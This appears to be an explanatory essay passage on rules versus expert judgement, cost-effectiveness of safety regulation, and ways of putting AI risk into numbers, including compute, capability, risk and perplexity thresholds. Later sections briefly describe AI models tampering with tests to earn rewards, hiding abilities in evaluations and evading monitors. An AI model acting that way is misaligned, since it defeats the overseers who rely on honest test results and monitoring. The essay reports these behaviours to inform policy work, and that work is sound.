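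In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons between experts and "mechanical" methods, meaning formal procedures that always produce the same prediction from the same information. On average, the mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate. They won 46 percent of the comparisons, the experts won 6 percent, and 48 percent were ties, meaning that neither side was clearly more accurate. Recht reports similar results from a 2006 review of 48 predictions, in which statistical methods won 52 percent and experts 10 percent.

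Some psychologists rejected the whole approach. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because the pattern of his own life will decide whether he does. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to doctors who argued this way that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be useless too.

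Recht shows that the formula's advantage follows almost directly from the way researchers keep score. Suppose 30 percent of the men with a certain record reoffend. A forecaster gives each of them the same probability *p*, and the penalty is the squared distance between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for a new crime and 0 for none. The average penalty is

0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*²

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.3. A forecaster who says 50 percent for everyone has an average penalty of 0.25. As long as the next group of men resembles the last one, the best prediction from the record is the past rate. An expert can improve on it only by noticing something the record leaves out.

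### Formulas with the wrong weights

Statisticians normally choose a formula's weights by fitting them to past cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that much cruder weights, including equal ones, also do well.

Suppose a university wants to add applicants' exam scores and grades together. It first has to put both on the same scale by counting how many standard deviations (a measure of spread) each is above or below the average. If exam scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 50, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an applicant with 750 and 3.3 gets 2 − 1 = 1. An applicant with 680 and 3.7 gets 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and ranks higher.

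Dawes compared several methods by how well their predictions correlated with the outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The random weights had the right sign but a random size. The last column shows fitted weights tested on new cases.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
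| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time and better than the fitted weights three times out of four. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes estimated that they do better than equal weights only with at least 15 or 20 cases per factor. The judges' 0.19 in the last row is unreliable because it comes from only 23 students. A correlation of 0.48 leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained, so the equal-weight formula was a poor predictor for individual students.

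Dawes also predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex.

Experts are still essential, because someone has to know which factors matter and in which direction. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors identified the relevant features of each biopsy but combined them poorly. They recorded the features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the recorded features did predict survival.

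### The same case, two answers

Formulas outperform experts partly because experts are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from personality tests, then built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. For 26 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the clinician. Each formula applied the same policy to every patient and contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked.

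Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, call this chance variation in judgement "noise". They measured it by asking many employees at two financial companies to put a dollar value on the same case files. They expressed the difference between two employees' values as a percentage of their average, so $600 and $1,000 differ by 50 percent. Executives expected differences of 5 to 10 percent, but the average was 48 percent at one company and 60 percent at the other. Employees with at least five years' experience disagreed about as much as everyone else. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that underwriters at an insurance company set prices for identical policies that differed by a median of 55 percent.

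Nobody needs to know the right answer to run a noise audit, so it is useful where the answer won't be known for years. A formula removes the noise completely, but it can still be biased, like a bathroom scale that always reads four pounds too low.

A rule can also help an official like Clara, who refuses good bets because she will be blamed for the ones that lose. If her employer has told her to accept every bet with an average payoff above a certain level, she can point to the rule when a bet loses. This benefit depends on who writes the rule, since a legislator who fears the same blame may set the limit on risk too low.

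### What newer comparisons found

The older evidence is weaker than its size suggests. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews of methods for predicting reoffending and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, and 89 percent had serious flaws. Many had used court or administrative decisions in place of experts' judgements. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, then pooled 31 studies, with 45,673 judgements in total, that directly compared the tools with unstructured judgement. The tools were better at predicting violent, sexual and general reoffending, even after allowing for flaws in the studies.

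The evidence from medicine is less favourable to formulas. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies in which doctors and formulas predicted how patients would fare. The studies included 124 comparisons of discrimination, the ability to rank patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. Formulas discriminated significantly better in 25 percent of the comparisons and doctors in 28 percent, while the rest showed no significant difference. All but two of the studies had a high risk of bias.

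Four of the studies also compared calibration, and the formulas did better. Predictions are well calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the patients given a 20 percent chance of dying do die. Four studies are few, but calibration matters a great deal for numerical criteria. A regulator who forbids anything with more than a 5 percent chance of harm needs accurate probabilities, because a correct ranking of risks doesn't show which ones exceed 5 percent.

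### Lives per dollar

Rules can settle political disputes as well as individual cases. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which civil liberties groups opposed as needlessly destructive. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet ought to do, then asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on its power to stop an attacker, the injury it caused and the danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on which of these mattered most, so the researchers weighted them equally. The city council accepted the bullet with the highest score, which stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury.

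Governments can choose among safety measures in a similar way, by estimating what each costs per year of life saved and paying for the cheapest first. Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected estimates for 587 American measures in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. The money needed to save one year of life through the median toxin control would therefore save about 147 years through the median medical measure.

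Tengs and John Graham then studied 185 measures in more detail. In a summary for the think tank NCPA, Tengs mentions controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade. Tengs and Graham estimated that spending the same total on the most cost-effective measures would save about 60,000 more lives a year. If that is right, inconsistent safety decisions cause far more deaths than most of the dangers that frighten the public.

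In *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling criticized an earlier list of this kind by John Morrall, a government economist. Morrall's list gave costs from $100,000 to $72 billion per life saved. Many of the most expensive rules on it had never taken effect, so abolishing them would save no money. The list also counted little besides avoided deaths, leaving out benefits such as fewer non-fatal illnesses and less damage to nature.

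Her other main objection was to discounting, which gives future lives less weight than present ones. A limit on a carcinogen may prevent cancers that would appear 30 years later. At Morrall's rate of 10 percent a year, a life saved in 30 years counts for 0.057 of a life today, which makes the limit's cost per life saved look 17 times as high.

Donohue replied with a defence of discounting in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*. The usual argument for discounting is that refusing to do it leads to endless delay. Suppose $1 million saves ten lives this year. Invested at 3 percent, it will be $1.03 million next year and save 10.3 lives, and by the same reasoning waiting another year would be better still. Viscusi (2007) argued for applying one discount rate consistently to all the effects of a policy. The argument is good, but it doesn't support a rate as high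 as 10 percent. At 3 percent, the limit on the carcinogen would look 2.4 times as expensive instead of 17 times.

In *Saving Lives* (2003), Morrall answered the complaint about unadopted rules with a list of final rules, and the cost per life saved still varied enormously. The finding that governments pay very different prices for safety therefore still holds despite Heinzerling's critique. The figure of 60,000 lives is less secure, because many of the environmental measures that Tengs and Graham considered were also proposals that no agency had adopted. Much of the money also belongs to companies, so a government that excuses a phosphorus plant from installing a filter does not gain $2.8 million to spend on hospitals.

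### When a rule deserves trust

Meehl asked a narrow question. His cases had a short list of possible outcomes, the information fitted a fixed format, and he judged both sides by their average success. For open-ended questions he considered expertise indispensable. Taken together, the studies suggest four conditions under which a rule is likely to beat judgement:

- People agree on what the outcome is and can tell whether it happened.
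- There are many past cases, including plenty in which the outcome occurred.
- Future cases will resemble the past ones.
- Results arrive soon enough for someone to correct the rule.

Rare outcomes such as suicide are hard to predict, even with millions of people to study. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites a review of 17 models that classified people well overall but had an accuracy "near zero" in predicting a suicide. Suppose 100 people in a million will die by suicide next year, and a model identifies 80 of them while flagging 10 percent of everyone else. It will produce about 100,000 false alarms, and only about one in 1,250 of the people it flags will die by suicide that year.

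The third condition fails more often than users of a formula tend to notice. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the population changes, but Recht points out that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades after they stop working well.

Kahneman, who distrusted experts, and Gary Klein, who admired them, expected to disagree about skilled intuition but agreed on two conditions for it. The surroundings must contain reliable clues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Experienced nurses can recognise an infection in a newborn before blood tests show it, and fire commanders can sense that a building is about to collapse. But the commanders lack this skill in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has been damaged in a way they have never encountered.

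Rules therefore have their greatest advantage where the clues are real but too weak or too slow for one person to learn from experience. Where there are no usable clues, a rule will not work either. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts made no better long-range political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and they conclude that the task was impossible. Poor expert judgement in such a field does not show that a formula would succeed.

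### The professor's broken leg

Meehl imagined a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that should put his chance of going near zero rather than at 90 percent, because that figure comes from weeks when he could walk.

Meehl accepted such exceptions, but wanted someone to count how often the people making them turned out to be right. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 70 cases out of 100, and an official overrules it in ten of the 100. If the formula was right in six of those ten, the official is right in only four, and overall accuracy drops to 68%. Overruling helps only if the official is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the formula.

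Real officials often fall short of that. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with worse employees on average. Prison and probation services commonly let staff change an offender's risk score, a power that *Betting Against the Odds* calls important but little studied. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found that risk scores in Ontario predicted reoffending less well after staff had changed them.

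People may also abandon a rule when they see it fail. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had ever done better. A person's mistakes are usually harder to spot than a formula's. Kahneman and colleagues recommend that managers keep the power to overrule a formula but use it only in clear-cut cases.

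### Two questions about AI

A numerical rule is well suited to judging whether a deployed AI product makes too many mistakes. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) pooled trials of doctors working with language models and found factual error rates of about 26 to 36 percent in documentation. Suppose a hospital decides to use an AI system to write medical notes only if fewer than 5 percent of the notes contain a factual error. Reviewers check 1,000 notes and find errors in 30. The estimated rate is 3 percent, and the true rate probably lies between 2 and 4 percent, so the system passes. If they had checked only 100 notes and found errors in three, the true rate could be as high as 8.5 percent, and they would need to check more notes.

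All four conditions hold here, or the hospital can make them hold. Reviewers can compare a note with the patient's record, errors are common enough to count, and the results come back within days. The hospital has to repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model. It also has to define an error precisely enough for two reviewers to agree, and a noise audit would check whether they do. A senior doctor who tried the system for a week and trusted a general impression would probably do worse than the rule.

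The chance that AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe meets none of the four conditions. People disagree about which outcomes count, there are no past cases, the models change within months, and feedback would come too late to correct anything. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that the yearly chance is below one in 1,000, people would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the danger would have to stay the same throughout.

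A supporter of rules could reply that equal-weight formulas don't need data on past outcomes. A regulator could score each model on its dangerous abilities, the weakness of its safeguards and the number of people with access, then add up the scores. But Dawes had reason to trust such formulas because researchers had checked them against real outcomes in similar tasks. The regulator would also need to know whether each factor raises or lowers risk, and wide access to a model may help defenders as much as attackers. Even a good score of this kind would only rank models. Dawes defended his method on the grounds that most social choices are comparative, such as picking the best students or the best bullet. A regulator can't tell from a ranking whether any of the models is safe enough to release.

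Expert judgement of catastrophe is still untrustworthy, since nobody has had practice at it with feedback, but rules can help a regulator with some decisions. A regulator could use the ranking to decide which models to examine first. It could also test whether a safeguard blocks known attacks, because testers can run thousands of attempts and count how many succeed. And it could give several teams the same evidence about a model and measure how far their estimates of the danger differ. If one team estimates 1 percent and another 20 percent, a limit of 5 percent would permit or forbid the same model depending on which team the regulator asked.

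## How AI risk is put into numbers

Even if one team of experts puts the chance of harm at 1 percent and another puts it at 20 percent, a regulator can enforce a numerical rule based on something testers can measure. Most numerical rules about AI apply to what a model can do or how much computing power its developer used to train it, in the hope that these measures rise and fall with the danger.

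### Limits on risk and limits on stand-ins

A risk threshold is a limit on risk itself, combining a probability with a severity. For example, a threshold could require that an AI system not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants already use risk thresholds, but AI companies and lawmakers have mostly preferred proxies for risk.

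| What the rule limits | Example | When a developer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion (invented figures) | Never directly, only by estimate |
| Capability | A model can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat (OpenAI's framework of April 2025) | After training, by testing |
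| Training compute | 10²⁵ computing operations (EU AI Act) | Before training starts |
| Prediction error | No model may have a log-perplexity below 0.70 (invented figure) | During the first stage of training |

When a model crosses a capability or compute threshold, its developer usually faces extra requirements rather than a ban. Under the AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer must meet stricter requirements.

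Compute is the easiest of these to measure and the least closely related to harm. Better algorithms let developers get more ability out of each operation, so increasingly capable models can stay under a fixed limit. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a model that just reaches the limit today could be matched in two years with a ninth of the compute. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

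They consider risk thresholds the most principled option because people want to prevent harm, and a test score is not itself a harm. A company that sets an acceptable level of risk in advance cannot raise it later to fit an inconvenient estimate. It can also compare different dangers and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk the most. And it can replace a safety measure that proves useless, which is harder when a rule prescribes the measure.

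Risk thresholds depend on decent risk estimates, and Koessler and colleagues think that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable. A company that may release its product only if the estimate is low also has an incentive to produce a low one. They therefore recommend a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead.

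Suppose a government will accept at most 0.1 additional serious attacks a year from any one model. Its analysts estimate that a model that solves half the tasks in a test would lead to 0.05 additional attacks a year, and one that solves nearly all of them would lead to 0.3. The capability threshold should lie between those two scores. A developer whose model solves nearly all the tasks would need safeguards that prevent two thirds of the attacks, to bring the estimate down from 0.3 to 0.1.

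From then on, testers only have to measure how many tasks a model solves and how well its safeguards work. But any mistake in the analysts' estimate carries over to the threshold. If the stronger model would really cause 0.9 additional attacks a year, the same safeguards would reduce that only to 0.3, three times what the government meant to allow, and the model would still pass every test.

### What companies have promised

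At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capability instead of by estimated risk. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, normally in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier above any their model has reached. They must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but they may do so in words. A company can therefore follow the Code without stating what probability of disaster it would accept.

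In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a review of twelve companies' safety frameworks. SaferAI found that the frameworks generally set no quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a numerical limit on the risk the company is prepared to take.

### Estimating the damage from cyberattacks

SaferAI has also tried to show how such numbers could be produced. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, argue that testing capabilities alone can't tell a company how much its safeguards reduce risk, or whether the reduction is enough. They estimate the yearly damage from a given type of attack with a simple product:

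expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $400,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and $20 million in damage a year. Now suppose AI attracts ten more groups, lets each group make 30 attempts, raises the success rate to 8 percent and raises the damage per success to $500,000. The annual damage is then 60 × 30 × 0.08 × $500,000, or $72 million. That is 3.6 times as high, although no single factor rose by more than 60 percent.

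To turn this formula into an estimate, Murray and colleagues first had to choose which attacks to study. They described each scenario by the kind of target, the kind of attack and the kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. There were far too many combinations to model, so they favoured those that had been common in the past and dropped any that were unrealistic, nearly identical to another, or unlikely to change much with AI. This left nine scenarios, ranging from fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. They counted only economic damage, although attacks on critical infrastructure can also kill people.

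For each scenario they estimated a baseline, the damage to expect if attackers got no real benefit from AI. They took the figures from government agencies, police, security companies and case studies, and most of the figures dated from before criminals used AI widely. An expert reviewed every baseline.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues split it into the steps an attacker has to complete, using a public catalogue of 14 types of step. One failure ends the attack, so the overall chance is the product of the chances for the individual steps, each calculated assuming the previous step succeeded. In the invented example, four steps with chances of 50, 50, 80 and 25 percent would give the 5 percent. If AI raises only the hardest step, from 25 to 40 percent, the overall chance rises to 8 percent. Making the 80 percent step certain would raise it only to 6.25 percent.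 Engineers use this general method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to estimate the chance of an accident from the chances of its parts. Applied to attacks, it simplifies a good deal, because real attackers can partly succeed at a step or try optional steps that help.

### From test scores to estimates

To connect these factors to what AI systems can do, Murray and colleagues then reviewed more than 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. In October 2025 the top scores they used were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench.

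Experts then had to judge what a score would mean in practice. They estimated how many more criminals would attack, and how often they would succeed, if they had an AI system that could solve a particular puzzle and all the easier ones. Several of the scenarios depend on deceiving people, but the benchmarks contain no tasks that involve deception, so for those steps the experts had to guess how well the AI system could deceive from evidence about other skills.

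Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, in which criminals lock up a small company's data and demand a ransom. The scenario had ten factors to estimate at each of five levels of AI ability, so each expert had 50 estimates to make. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasoning at an online workshop led by superforecasters and made all their estimates again. This kind of procedure is called expert elicitation. It can't supply missing facts, but it makes people state their uncertainty and explain their reasoning to others who disagree.

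A computer simulation combines the experts' answers. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values together. One run might produce $9 million and the next $140 million. After many runs, the results form a curve that shows how likely each level of damage is, which is closer to what Kaplan and Garrick wanted than a single figure. Each run uses only one expert's answers because they may be related. Someone who expects AI to attract many more criminals may also expect those criminals to do more damage, and mixing experts would lose that connection.

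In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated damage above the baseline. Murray and colleagues had picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, which makes this result less surprising. They also assumed that attackers could use a model's dangerous abilities without restriction, either by getting around its safeguards or by altering a model that anyone can download. To estimate the risk from a well-guarded model, a regulator would have to work out how often its safeguards hold and reduce the totals accordingly.

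### How far the experts were apart

The nine experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

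Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with their distance from the group average. The correlation was 0.38 on average, but it was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, so at least some experts were hardly less certain when they disagreed with the others. That isn't necessarily a fault, because an expert with better information should be confident, and all nine could be wrong together.

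When experts disagree this much, the choice of average matters. If eight experts estimate $10 million and the ninth estimates $1 billion, the median is $10 million and the mean is $120 million. In the ransom scenario, the mean of the simulated totals lay above the middle half of the results, which happens when a few very large values pull it up. A regulator who used the mean would be relying mostly on the most worried experts, but using the median instead would ignore how worried they were.

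### Language models as estimators

The nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, too many for human experts, who needed weeks or months to complete a single scenario. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In the ransom scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Because the formula multiplies its factors, moderate differences in each can produce a large difference in the total. If two estimators agree on the chance of success, but one puts the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each 55 percent lower, that estimator's total will be 0.45³, or about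 9 percent, of the other's. In the study, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increases total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

Murray and colleagues conclude that the language model may have underestimated the total risk, which would affect the eight scenarios that no group of human experts worked on. But the human experts may have overestimated it. Neither set of figures can be checked, because nobody has a record of how much damage criminals do at each benchmark score.

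The five imaginary experts agreed with one another more closely than the real ones did, but that is weak evidence that they were right, because they were all the same model and would tend to share its errors. For some factors, the model also predicted less extra harm from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task, even though it had been told that the more capable AI could do both. The real experts mostly avoided this inconsistency.

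Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrations rather than forecasts, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Putting numbers on a risk can still help experts find where they disagree. If one expert calls a risk "high" and another calls it "moderate", they may not know why they differ, or even whether they do. With numerical totals that are ten times apart, they can see that they disagree and compare the factors one by one. They might find that they agree about nearly everything except how many criminals would take up this kind of attack, a question police data could help to settle.

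The calculation also involved a good deal of human judgement before anyone estimated anything. Murray and colleagues chose the scenarios, the steps an attack requires, and the benchmark to represent each skill, and they gave every expert's opinion equal weight. Only experts willing to spend weeks on the work took part, and the 34 who did not join might have answered differently. Counting only dollars was partly a decision about which harms matter, as any choice of unit is. The simulation reflects the experts' uncertainty about the factors, but not the possibility that the list of factors is wrong.

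### A limit on prediction error

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure that requires no experts and that developers already calculate whenever they train a model. He hopes it can help rival companies agree on how fast to develop AI.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving maths problems or writing software, and the training process rewards good results. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. To calculate it, developers take a text that the model has not seen and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

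loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e*^loss

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50, 25, 50 and 25 percent. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04, and the perplexity is 2.8. This means the model's average uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that gave each actual token a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so people also call it log-perplexity.

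Pachocki published OpenAI's results, measured on the company's internal code. According to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. Soon after OpenAI's staff began using the recent model, they solved one long-standing maths problem after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring AI systems will keep pace.

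Pachocki therefore suggests "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would stop at each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He considers ordinary benchmarks poorly suited to this because models soon solve nearly all the tasks in them, whereas perplexity has been a consistent measure for years, and models have gained new abilities as it has fallen.

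Pachocki expects important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. A limit of 0.70 would therefore rule out unfamiliar models, but nobody could say how much harm that would prevent.

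It is also hard to tell how much time such a limit would gain. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change comes from how OpenAI took the measurements, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a fairly small amount of text.

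### Kaplan's reply

Two weeks later Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, noted that companies rarely share such data, and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

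Loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. To show how much that leaves out, Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Faisal gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
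| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan infers that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability, but a high loss does not guarantee a maximum. A regulator setting a safety limit wants to know that every permitted model is below some level of ability, and loss cannot guarantee this.

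The history of OpenAI's models supports him. Don't Worry About the Vase, a blog by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite nearly three years of rapid progress. But pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, and the recent successes in mathematics came with a lower loss. Perplexity missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 but may reflect more of the progress now. Pachocki had also mentioned this limitation himself and proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, so the objection is decisive only against a limit based on loss alone.

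Kaplan also objects that developers could cheat by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he thinks they would lose almost nothing by doing this. For instance, because OpenAI measures loss on program code, a developer might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later.

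A limit that applies only to pretraining would give even honest developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where they could keep improving their models. Kaplan considers this the riskier stage. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its developer did not intend. For example, a model rewarded for writing software that passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Nobody has tried such a limit, so how strongly it would push developers towards reinforcement learning is a guess. But they moved heavily into it when it paid off commercially, and a cap on pretraining would make it pay off more.

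### When the measure becomes the target

Kaplan's point about cheating is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. Loss was a fair guide to the quality of pretraining while nobody gained from a high loss, but once a high loss allows a company to keep going, the company has a reason to raise the loss without lowering the quality.

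All the other limits can be gamed too, though some are harder to game than others. A company can stay under a compute threshold by improving its algorithms, which takes real research and leaves the model just as capable. It can stay under a risk threshold by choosing optimistic experts, and the nine experts in SaferAI's study disagreed enough to make this possible. A company that wants to sell its model has less reason to understate the model's capability, because customers look at the same scores. This protection disappears when a company keeps a model for its own use. According to Faisal, the lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve is for a system that the company uses internally and has not released.

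A regulator can make gaming harder by testing models itself, keeping the test material secret and changing it from time to time. But each change makes new results harder to compare with old ones, and the main attraction of perplexity was that it stays the same. Companies' figures already can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own data. Kaplan's and Pachocki's curves, for example, can be compared only in shape. Mowshowitz thinks this is acceptable to begin with, because the change from one model to the next within a company matters most. But it would be a serious problem for a shared limit, because a figure of 0.70 measured on OpenAI's code can't be applied to Anthropic's data.

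### Several measures at once

On 30 November, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests without naming a concrete measure. Four days later, Kaplan named several. He wants companies to track the finished model's ability, after reinforcement learning, with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. He also wants them to test whether a model can evade monitoring and to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors inside the companies would verify the results, including for unreleased models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Ben Lorica (2026) likewise thinks that AI's share of the work of developing new models and progress in monitoring models deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

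These measures reflect danger more directly than loss does. A model that can evade its monitors is clearly a hazard, while a model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 is a hazard only if Pachocki's expectation about new abilities turns out to be right. But these measures are also harder to define. For example, one company could measure AI's contribution to its research by the share of code it writes, and another by how much sooner a project is finished. Writing half of a project's code may save very little time if the staff spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

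Someone would also have to decide what happens when the measures disagree. Suppose each of three measures misses 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough to stop a model, only 2.7 percent of dangerous models get through (0.3³), but 27 percent of safe ones are stopped (1 − 0.9³). If all three measures have to flag it, hardly any safe models are stopped, but about two thirds of dangerous ones get through. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that hides its abilities in one test may well hide them in the others, so even stopping a model on one flag would probably miss more than 2.7 percent of dangerous models.

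## Value choices inside a risk measure

A regulator who stops an AI model when any one of three tests flags it, instead of waiting for all three, has decided that letting a dangerous model through is worse than stopping several safe ones. The regulator can't derive that value judgment from the test results. Anyone who quantifies a risk has to make similar judgments throughout, so two careful analysts can start from the same records and report different risks.

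### Which harms count

Suppose one power plant kills three people a year and injures ten, while another kills two and injures 200. An analyst who counts only deaths will call the second plant safer. If an injury counts as a hundredth of a death, the totals are 3.1 and 4, and the first plant is safer. The order changes once an injury counts for more than 1/190 of a death, and the analyst can't determine from accident records how much an injury should count.

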